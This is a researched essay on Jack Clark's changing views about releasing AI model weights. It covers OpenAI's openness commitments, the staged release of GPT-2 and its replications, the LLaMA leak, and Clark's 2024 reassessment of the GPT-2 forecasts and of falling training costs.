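# Jack Clark on openness and the release of AI model weights

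## What releasing a model means, and how open OpenAI set out to be

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. He began as a technology reporter at The Register and moved to Bloomberg, where he was, in his words, "the world's only neural network reporter". He worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020, first as strategy and communications director and later as policy director.

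Since 2019 Clark has written repeatedly, alone and with co-authors, about whether developers should release powerful AI models for anyone to download. Readers can easily confuse his own opinions with the policies of the two companies he has worked for. A policy director speaks for an organisation, and it takes some care to work out when he is also speaking for himself.

### Weights, and the steps from closed to open

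A modern AI model is a neural network, a program with a huge number of internal connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one part of the network influences another. A training program sets the weights automatically. Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI labs share their work, describes this process for language models as a guessing game in which the model receives text from the internet and predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the weights according to how the prediction turned out. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion weights.

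When training ends, the weights are a file. Anyone with the file, some code to run it and a large enough computer can run the model. Making the file is the hard part. Shevlane's crude formula is that a trained model results from code plus data plus computing power. Someone with only the research paper and the code must therefore still gather the data and pay for the computing to train the model, which someone with the weights can skip.

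Between locking the file away and publishing everything, a developer has several options. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer uses the model.
- Gradual or staged access: the developer opens the model up in steps.
- Hosted access: outsiders use the model on a site that the developer runs.
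- Cloud-based or API access: outsiders' own programs send requests to the model, which stays on the developer's side.
- Downloadable access: anyone can fetch some components, usually including the weights.
- Fully open: weights, source code, training data and documentation are all public.

Everyday vocabulary is less precise than this. People usually call a model "closed" if its weights stay with the developer, even when millions of customers use it through a website. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer releases the other components. "Open source" ought to mean only the last level, but Clark and the press often use it for open-weight models too. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also notes that the term is used loosely, and adds that the benefits and risks depend on exactly which components the developer makes public.

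The second level, staged release, describes timing more than access. For GPT-2, it meant publishing smaller versions of the model first, with time between releases to study their effects. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a different sequence, with research papers first, then access through a service, and finally the weights. In both sequences, the developer can stop at any step but cannot take back what it has already released.

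### What a download allows

Suppose a company trains a model to draft emails but to refuse requests for messages that pose as a bank. A fraudster who uses the model through the company's website has to send every request to the company's computers. The company can log and filter his requests, limit how many he makes in an hour, and close his account. If he finds a wording that gets around the refusal, the company can fix the problem for every user at once.

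Now suppose the company publishes the weights and the fraudster downloads them. He runs the model offline on his own machine, so nobody sees what he asks. He trains it further on scam emails until it stops refusing. When the company finds out, it can take the file off its website, but his copy keeps working, and so do the copies he has given to friends.

Safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, fail here in two ways. Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the company's computers, so they never reach the fraudster's machine. The model's refusals are part of the weights, so they do reach it, but anyone who has the weights can train them out. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that offers a model only through a controlled interface can still enforce its rules of use, monitor use, and revoke access.

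Honest users want the weights for much the same reasons. A hospital could run the email model on patient letters without sending them to anybody, and retrain it on its own medical vocabulary. It could also keep using the model for ten years without worrying that the company might change or withdraw it. There is no obvious way to give the hospital this independence through a public download without also giving it to the fraudster.

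### Four kinds of openness

Besides a model's weights, a lab can publish papers that describe how the system works and how well it performed, and the code used to train or run it. It can also publish what it knows about the risks, such as test results, known failures and ways people might misuse the model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that firms often release a technical paper with a new model and, more recently, a "model card", a short document that typically covers intended uses and limits.

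A lab can easily do one of these without another. It can release weights and say almost nothing about what its safety tests found, or withhold the weights and publish a long account of the dangers. Clark's views on the four have not changed together either. By 2018 he was already asking developers for more restraint in what they released, while complaining that companies disclosed too little about how fast their technology was improving.

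### From the founding pledge to the Charter

OpenAI's original pledge was narrower than the promise to give everything away that its name suggests. In the founding announcement of 11 December 2015, which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers "to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world.

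That covers papers and code but contains no promise about weights, and researchers were only encouraged to publish, not required to. The founders also wrote that it was hard to fathom how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", but they drew no conclusion about what to withhold. Clark had not yet joined, so none of this is evidence of his views.

The line between code and weights probably mattered less in 2015, which gives some support to a more generous reading of the pledge. Models were smaller, and other groups could often retrain them from a published description. Shevlane points out that the gap between a paper with its code and the trained model widened as models grew. A lab could keep publishing papers and code at the same rate while each year giving away less of what it could do.

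OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still describes the aim of broad distribution in similar terms. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". A company can pursue that aim by selling access to a model whose weights it never releases.

OpenAI first formally qualified its commitment to openness in its Charter, a statement of principles from the spring of 2018. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

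This is a weak commitment. It is a forecast that includes no test for when a result is too dangerous to publish, doesn't specify who decides, and doesn't mention weights. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Those two aims can conflict, because a lab that withholds a model to prevent harm also keeps the power of that model for itself. The forecast was still unusual because, according to Shevlane, OpenAI was the only prominent AI lab making this argument in public at the time.

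### The Malicious Use report

Much of the thinking behind that argument had already appeared in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February of that year. The report surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Clark is third of its 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution, so he presumably did a good deal of the work. But readers can't tell from the report which passages he would have defended alone.

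Brundage and colleagues make four main recommendations, none of which is that researchers publish less. They want policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning it can be used for both good and harm. They also want the field to borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

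The authors list openness as one of four areas for further research. Researchers at the time normally put their papers online, often with code. The authors grant that this speeds research and spreads the benefits, but they worry that it also gives attackers new tools. They ask whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay a finding for security reasons, as computer security researchers do when they give a software maker time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

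They offer several mechanisms for study and decline to choose between them:

- Pre-publication risk assessment. Before publishing, researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available, and decide on that basis how much to share.
- Central access licensing. Customers would use a capability through a provider's computers, under terms and conditions, without getting the underlying code.
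- Selective sharing. Researchers would give hazardous results only to organisations that meet certain criteria, such as good security or a willingness to accept inspections. If the group found no harm in wider circulation, publication would follow.

"Openness is not a binary variable", the authors write in an appendix. They describe a scale that runs from a vague account of a result, through pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), to source code with trained models and tutorials. The less a lab shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result, which lowers the risk of misuse but also slows down legitimate researchers. Their example of something perhaps too risky to publish in full is software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful to fraudsters, although security researchers might also want it for testing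 defences.

Central access is close to what AI companies now sell, and the authors recognized its benefits and problems early. A provider can limit how fast customers use a model, which makes mass fraud harder, and can take legal action against those who break the terms. But well-meaning researchers lose access to the technology along with everyone else, and clever users may be able to reconstruct a model by querying it often enough. The arrangement also concentrates power in the providers, which some people at the workshop thought was the biggest threat from AI. The authors treated that threat as outside their scope, a large omission in a discussion of who should hold the technology.

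They also ask whether there is "enough of a technology gap" to stop people without access from building the same thing. Withholding a model achieves little if a rival can publish an equivalent a month later. They do not answer the question, but they doubt that controlling code could ever be enough, since some people will not comply and well-resourced attackers can steal what they want. They are more hopeful about keeping dangerous tools from less capable attackers.

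The paper warns labs not to use fear of misuse as an excuse to close off more than necessary, for instance when their real motive is commercial competition. It recommends that labs explain publicly why they hold something back, so that others can judge their reasons.

On the day the report was released, Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, signed a summary on the company's website, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). It describes pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing as "potential solutions", which is slightly more favorable than the report, where they are open questions. The summary mentions no model and announces no change in what OpenAI would publish.

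### What Clark wrote under his own name

There is a little evidence of Clark's own view before 2019. Clark (2018), in *Import AI #83*, introduced the report to his newsletter's readers with a warning about well-meaning developers who "unwittingly release AI platforms that bad people can modify". He thought malicious actors would probably pervert AI, because people had done so with basically every other significant technology, such as the axe, which can cut down a tree or cut off a head. Clark was writing in his own voice, although he was describing a report he had helped to write. The danger he picks out, modification, is the one most relevant to downloadable models.

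Two months later he testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) argued that the usual policy tools did not seem to fit AI, because its capabilities are software that spreads widely, runs on ordinary hardware and comes from developers all over the world. He wanted developers to change their ethical norms instead, so that they would "think twice before releasing" anything that others could easily turn to harmful ends, and he asked them to look at their own work as an attacker would. He also objected to self-driving car companies keeping their performance figures secret, and urged the government to measure AI progress itself.

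Clark testified as OpenAI's representative and attached its Charter, so the testimony is weaker evidence of his own views than the newsletter. The written text switches between "we" and "I". FedScoop quoted him as saying at the hearing, "I believe existing regulatory tools are and will be insufficient". It seems fair to credit him with the general position that developers should sometimes hold back and that norms would have to do much of what law would otherwise do. He gave no view on publishing weights in either the newsletter's warning or the testimony, so it would not be fair to credit him with one. In praising the Charter, he was praising the practice of making public commitments, and he did not single out its sentence on publishing.

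At this point, publication norms, researchers' shared expectations about what to publish and when, were still a topic for reports and hearings. One of the Malicious Use authors at OpenAI, whom Shevlane does not name, later told him that "for things like publication norms, talk is cheap", and that doing something about it was harder. OpenAI tried to do something in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model.

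## The argument for releasing GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt in a similar style for a page or more. It also often failed, repeating itself, changing the subject without warning and sometimes describing fires burning under water. On well-covered topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its samples were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

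OpenAI withheld the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size. Clark signed the announcement with six colleagues, so its wording isn't his alone, although The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* credited its central sentence to him. His individual statements from that year come mostly from interviews, where he still spoke as OpenAI's policy director.

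### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's February announcement contained no release schedule, only a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May the company adopted staged release, along with "partnership-based sharing", its term for giving the larger models early to selected outside researchers.

| 2019 | Model made public | Published with it | Still withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
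| 14 February | 124 million weights | Technical paper; code for generating text | The three larger models, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million weights | Sample texts from all four models; part of the training data; a first analysis of detection | The two largest models, which partners could use |
| August | 774 million weights | Technical report; a legal agreement for sharing models | The largest model, which partners could use |
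| November | 1.5 billion weights | Code; a program for detecting GPT-2's text | None of the four models |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish an equivalent, whether anyone was already misusing the small version, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar. Outsiders could see which factors OpenAI had considered, but it set no threshold for any of them, so they couldn't tell what would have led it to stop releasing larger models.

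OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* was slightly more specific. The company planned to release the full model within a few months, but a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that. Four institutions were by then studying both models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the models. The University of Oregon tested the models for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still identify GPT-2's text after someone retrained it on specialised material.

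This was close to the "selective sharing" that the Malicious Use report had listed as a research question a year earlier. OpenAI published its legal agreement so that other labs could copy the arrangement. But staged release depends on the withheld weights not leaking, and each new holder is another place they could leak from. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

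### The four premises

OpenAI's case for holding back, put together from the announcement and from what its staff said at the time, runs roughly like this:

1. People could use GPT-2 to do harm. OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing.
2. More capable models would follow. GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the weights and training data, and OpenAI expected more computing power and data to bring further gains.
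3. Delay buys time. Fewer groups would be able to rebuild the model at first, and everyone else could study it and prepare.
4. Researchers need practice in holding back before the stakes rise.

Unlike the other premises, the need for practice would hold even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. It also seems to be the premise Clark cared about most. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change "if we have two or three more years of progress". In August he told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that a field capable of building general AI would have to draw on "a huge amount of historical examples" when it made dangerous decisions. Where no examples existed, he said, you had to generate your own evidence, "which is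 what we're doing".

So showing that GPT-2 was a mediocre propaganda tool would not have refuted Clark. But even as a rehearsal, the staged release kept the full model from researchers who wanted it, and OpenAI had justified that to the public mainly by citing the danger. OpenAI did call the decision an experiment in its announcement and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

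### How much harm GPT-2 could do

In February the danger was mostly conjecture. The partners' studies later provided some figures on it, and OpenAI drew on those studies for *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the technical report that Clark co-wrote.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model prompts of one or two sentences and showed the stories it wrote to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes the first round, on 24 July 2019, which had four groups of 125 people. One group read a real New York Times story about North Korea, and the other three read stories by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found the GPT-2 text credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

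That is a small gap, but a person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, to imitate how a disinformation team might work. The study therefore measured what GPT-2 could do with an editor. This is probably the right thing to measure for someone worried about propaganda, but it doesn't show that the model could flood the internet with convincing articles without human help.

The Cornell team also asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger models out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small gain of 0.19 between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

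There are two reasons to be careful with that inference. First, the researchers tested the three sizes on three different dates, so a small difference could partly reflect who answered. Second, the comparison uses the previous release as its baseline. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million model, but by November the 774-million model was already public, so OpenAI only had to consider what the full model would add to that. A developer that always reasons this way could release a very dangerous model through a series of small steps, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before.

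Detection was the main technical defence under study. In August OpenAI reported that automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90% range, and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. The requirement is so high because people write so much. If a website receives a million genuine posts a day and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, moderators have 50,000 false alarms to deal with every day. At 0.1% they have 1,000, which a team might manage.

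By November OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It had trained an existing language model to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. OpenAI did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone, and wanted to combine it with human judgment and metadata, such as the account that posted a text. Larger models' text was harder to detect, but detectors trained on it were more reliable. This gave OpenAI a reason to publish the full model, since people building detectors needed its output. OpenAI published the detector too, though it conceded that this would help adversaries evade detection.

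The Middlebury researchers, who worked on extremism, retrained versions of GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that produced synthetic propaganda for each. Detectors did poorly on this text, although the researchers thought detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The researchers showed that a motivated group could do this, but they did not find a group that had.

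By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The evidence is also limited because the public had only the smaller models during those nine months, and because successful fake text goes unnoticed. Still, if GPT-2 had produced a lot of crude automated spam, someone would probably have noticed.

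The evidence from 2019 suggested that GPT-2 was good enough to help propagandists, but there was little sign that they were interested in it. OpenAI took the same studies as reasons for both caution and release. In August it said the credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", in the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model.

### How much time the delay bought

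Brundage and colleagues had left open whether withholding a model achieves much when others can build their own. OpenAI acknowledged at the start that some researchers could reproduce its results, and claimed only that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this".

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated that limit in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. The earlier GPT took eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this to allow for mistakes. Someone with more patience could buy eight processors and a machine to run them for about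 $20,000 and wait ten months.

Howard thought the extra time to prepare was worth having. He compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" in computer security, a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone can prepare. But a cost of $100,000 would not stop the foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, who worried him most, and it would stop small organisations that might build defences. When asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he said, "Frankly, I don't know."

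His estimate was about right. By the end of August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained their own 1.5-billion-weight version and published the weights. Google provided the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. On most standard tests their copy predicted text about as well as the original. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads of the dataset a month.

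Gokaslan and colleagues said they published their replication of GPT-2 because many others could do what two beginners had done, and because the models were the best available tool for detecting text written by similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's restraint was slowing research on countermeasures more than it was slowing replication. Clark later decided that the caution had provoked some of the copying.

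OpenAI, by contrast, saw the summer as evidence that labs could coordinate, though with difficulty, since it often didn't know whom to contact at another organisation or how to discuss unreleased work. In August it said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a full-sized version. Hugging Face had decided not to release a large version, Grover's developers had held back their largest ones, and the start-up AI21 Labs had published its text generator only at a size that was already public.

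Both descriptions are accurate. The delay kept a full-sized GPT-2 off the public internet for about six months, longer than the "couple of months" Howard had offered as a minimum. In that time researchers ran the Cornell survey and built better detectors. Kreps and McCain later credited OpenAI with using the delay to monitor the model and put safeguards in place, in *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, although they were partners with early access and so not disinterested. The delay could not keep the model from a government or a well-funded company.

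### Practice, publicity and the norms of research

Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to hold the model back was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists on condition that they publish nothing before a set time, so on 14 February a batch of articles appeared describing an AI as too dangerous to release. The Next Web acknowledged that such embargoes are routine but said the real news was a modest technical improvement. Howard found that the reaction from academics who study language was "largely (but not exclusively) negative", with many saying that OpenAI had withheld the model to generate hype.

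Clark came close to confirming part of this in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours interview he recorded with his OpenAI colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell on the day of the announcement. He compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with "we've made a slightly leaky mower", but OpenAI more or less had. He believed journalists thought the harmful side of AI got too little coverage, and he wanted to "see what happens if you talk to the press about that aspect". His "hypothesis" was that this might lead to a better discussion.

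The press attention, then, was deliberate. That doesn't mean the worry about misuse was a pretext, since a company that only wanted admiration would not normally advertise its product's faults. But the public read about something much more alarming than a slightly leaky mower. Six months later, MIT Technology Review still called GPT-2 a "fake-news-spewing AI" in a headline. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had also adopted a staged release for Grover, applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

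Brundage and Askell defended the openness of the decision. Brundage pointed out that labs had often kept models and code to themselves, but OpenAI was now doing so explicitly because of possible misuse and saying so in public to start a debate. Askell said people who disagreed could at least see roughly how OpenAI had reached its decision.

However, they could not check the claims behind it. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many researchers thought the strategy damaged academic norms of openness and made OpenAI's work harder to replicate and verify. The complaint was fair, because the samples in the announcement were hand-picked, as OpenAI admitted in a footnote, and outsiders could not produce their own from the full model. In May OpenAI partly met the objection by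 publishing about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, which let anyone study the large model's writing without its weights. Scientists outside the partnerships still had to take much on trust. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

According to CSET, people who worked on AI policy were mostly favourable, even those who doubted that GPT-2 was especially risky. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published articles on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked for the weights, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering a model's possible misuse before releasing it was the only sustainable way for the field to progress.

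The best test of whether restraint in releasing models could become a habit came from outside the labs. On 6 June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work had taken 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, with Google supplying most of the computing for free. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, and he asked people to try.

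Clark and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with Leahy for about an hour. Leahy wrote that Clark in particular had told him a lot about the model's possible dangers and something about how governments and intelligence agencies work. He came away grateful, but "still wasn't really convinced to not release". A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, changed his mind. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which he posted on 13 June, Leahy stood by most of his earlier views about GPT-2 but made nearly the same argument for practice as Clark. He wrote that "at some point in the future, someone will create something truly dangerous", and that by then researchers would need to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern, without punishing the colleague for it.

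Leahy gave up little by acting on it. With OpenAI's help, he had found that his copy was much worse than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares them on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, although he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model. He had already published his code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's May release. In a discussion of his post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the decision purely symbolic and suspected that Leahy had been persuaded in large part by attention from prestigious people.

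A symbol may have been enough for Clark, since he wanted to establish a precedent. But two months later the Brown students faced the same choice with a working copy, and they published it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for a model this easy to replicate, but that other developers might now consider it for their own models.

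By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, so finishing the staged release could achieve little beyond giving the field an example to study. OpenAI finished it anyway and published the full weights, saying that it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

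## Clark's doubts about closed models and his 2024 reassessment

Three years after OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, Clark complained that AI companies kept too much to themselves. In January 2023, Google published samples from MusicLM, a model that composes music from written descriptions, and said it had no plans to release the model. In *Import AI 316*, Clark (2023) thought Google was afraid of the questions MusicLM raised, such as whether it would enrich human culture or just repackage it. He wrote that the future had arrived but was "locked up in a datacenter, experimented with by small groups of people" who were afraid to use their own power.

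Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic, so he belonged to one of those small groups. He objected to companies alone deciding how to build and deploy such models, but he didn't ask Google to publish the weights. He wondered how AI might develop if "publicly funded research collectives" built the models and decided how to deploy them, which a public body could do while keeping the weights in its own data centre.

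Elsewhere in the issue, he doubted that companies could stay in control for long anyway. MosaicML, a start-up that sells cheap training, had calculated that it could train the image generator Stable Diffusion from scratch for about $160,000. The original had cost around $300,000 in mid-2022, according to the founder of the company behind it. Clark thought many policy questions would be easy if only a few rich companies could train important models, but "intractable" if anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars could. In May, Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 328* that MosaicML had cut the cost to under $50,000.

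### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who filled in a form. Clark drafted a $100 bet that the weights would be on a file-sharing network within six months. They appeared on one within days, before he had published the bet.

In *Import AI 319* and *Import AI 320* (2023), Clark described Meta's approach as "a kind of 'race to the bottom'", from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* presented him as an expert worried by the LLaMA leak, quoting this and his line that "the more models are out there, the more you're rolling the dice" on someone finding a dangerous capability. But Clark had introduced the line about dice as "some thinking" in the AI policy community and added, "I'm not claiming this is necessarily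 bad per se". He also expected people to do a lot of good science with LLaMA.

Clark was more definite about what the leak meant for regulators. Within days, people were running two of the leaked models on a MacBook, and someone got the smallest to run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. Once a model runs on a laptop, he wrote, it is "basically 'game over' from a control-regulation perspective". He called the episode a "lab leak" for AI and said its effects were not yet clear.

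A few weeks earlier, Clark had covered a case of misuse that ended very differently. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened a service that could clone a voice from a minute of audio. "Malicious Use" had given a similar capability in 2018 as an example of something perhaps too risky to publish. After anonymous users abused the service, ElevenLabs traced harmful recordings to the accounts that had made them, banned those accounts and introduced a paid tier. Meta could not take such measures once LLaMA's weights had leaked.

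Clark spent much of the rest of 2023 unsure what to conclude. In *Import AI 337*, Clark (2023) listed things that confused him, starting with whether a few large developers or a much wider group should build AI. He called AI safety "a real issue" and said current methods for aligning models were "juvenile" compared with what the models could do. But when he considered the most extreme policy responses, he kept thinking that "surely there are other ways to increase the safety of the ecosystem" without giving up so much access. He also insisted that "something must be done", because powerful capabilities were spreading widely with few controls.

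One of his doubts concerned a technical assumption behind many proposals for governing AI, that the best models need a huge number of computers packed closely together, which a government can find. In March, Clark had reported on OpenChatKit, a chatbot whose developers did the final stage of training on computers scattered across the internet. They compressed the traffic between machines from 172 terabytes to 1.95, and the work ran 93% as fast as on a data centre's network. They were adjusting an existing model, a much smaller job than training one from scratch, so the result did little to show that the best models could soon be trained outside data centres. Clark claimed only that nobody had much idea how far such methods could go.

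By December he had a more general objection. In *Import AI 351*, Clark (2023) wrote that if a government requires a licence to develop something, "people will work out a way to develop it untraceably". His evidence was Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous project for distributing models and code without a central host. One such project shows that some people want to evade control, but it doesn't show that many would succeed.

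### The GPT-2 forecasts, five years later

In June 2024, Clark applied these doubts to his own record in "GPT2, Five Years On", an essay in *Import AI 375*. He used "we" for what OpenAI had done in 2019 and "I" for his current view of it, so his opinions are fairly easy to distinguish from an employer's.

He began with the misuses that OpenAI had predicted in 2019, from misleading news to phishing. All of them had happened, he wrote, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and so far they had mattered less than OpenAI expected. "The internet still has integrity", in his words. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had been one that OpenAI hadn't listed, churning out low-grade articles to make money. (OpenAI had listed spam, which is not so far off.)

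Clark explains the bad timing by saying that he and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. Very few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and he doubted that even the technical parts of intelligence agencies came close. Abuse became common only when ordinary people could use the technology through a simple interface, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.ai for text, and websites or easy front ends to Stable Diffusion for images.

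This complicates the usual case against publishing weights. If convenience drives most everyday misuse, a closed model with an easy-to-use website could lead to more of it than weights that take some expertise to run. But the company behind the website can watch for abuse and close accounts, as ElevenLabs did. Someone also usually builds a simple interface for published weights before long, as people did for Stable Diffusion. And the explanation covers only common misuse, since a small, skilled group trying to do something much worse wouldn't need an easy-to-use interface.

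Clark concluded more generally that people who understand a technology can often say what it will make possible, but are bad at judging when it will happen, on what scale and how much harm it will do. He compared them to a trader who is right about a stock but goes broke before its price moves as predicted. He wrote that this becomes "a big problem" when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy.

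He also thought OpenAI should have done more experiments. "Strong claims demand strong evidence", he wrote, and OpenAI had warned of online impersonation without testing it, whereas a study comparing synthetic and real news articles had given the discussion some facts. The criticism is fair, but more experiments would not have fixed the forecasts, because it is much harder to design an experiment that predicts whether people will misuse a model than one that shows what the model can do. The 2019 studies showed that GPT-2 could write passable propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was using it that way.

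Clark didn't return to the argument he had seemed to care about most in 2019, that researchers needed practice in holding back before the stakes rose. The mistaken forecasts he listed don't count against that argument, because practice can be worthwhile even if the danger comes later than expected.

### Whether caution provoked the copies

Clark claimed that holding GPT-2 back had been counterproductive. He wrote that people saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to correct this, so the slow release "spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing similar models. His examples were CTRL (from the software company Salesforce), OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected that an ordinary release in February 2019 would have led to fewer replications, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

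Clark himself called this a "suspicion." Nobody released a model as good as GPT-2 in the normal way at the same time, so there is no way to tell how many copies a normal release would have prompted. Some of his examples also don't fit. The Brown students who made OpenGPT-2 gave practical reasons for publishing it, such as helping people detect synthetic text. Grover's developers held back their largest models, which suggests they were following OpenAI's example. Open release doesn't prevent replication either. Mosaic retrained Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, to show how cheaply it could train models.

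Even if the suspicion is right, the number of replications is a poor measure of how far a capability has spread, because people have less reason to rebuild a model they can download. An open release in February 2019 might have led to no replications and still given many more people the full GPT-2, nine months sooner. Clark's point is stronger as a claim about politics, because restrictions that people consider unjustified can create organised opposition that may outlast the original dispute.

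### What the falling cost shows

Clark's last lesson concerned the falling cost of training. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculated, using "napkin math", that improvements in computing and algorithms had cut the cost to about $250. To be careful, he doubled both figures, to $100,000 and $500, which leaves the ratio the same. He wrote that "you cannot control a technology" that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade.

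A drop from $50,000 to $250 is a factor of 200, or a little more than seven and a half halvings. Over 60 months, that is one halving about every eight months. The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If the true factor were 100, the cost would have halved about every nine months, and if it were 400, about every seven.

Clark was pricing a fixed level of capability, a model as good as GPT-2, and for that his conclusion seems right. By 2024 no government could have stopped people from training one. But over the same five years developers had moved on to far larger models, which few organisations could afford to build. To see the difference, suppose a new model costs $100 million to train, and suppose the cost of matching it falls at the rate Clark estimated for GPT-2 (it might well not):

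| Years after the model appears | Cost of training one as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $35 million |
| 2 | $12 million |
| 3 | $4 million |
| 5 | $500,000 |

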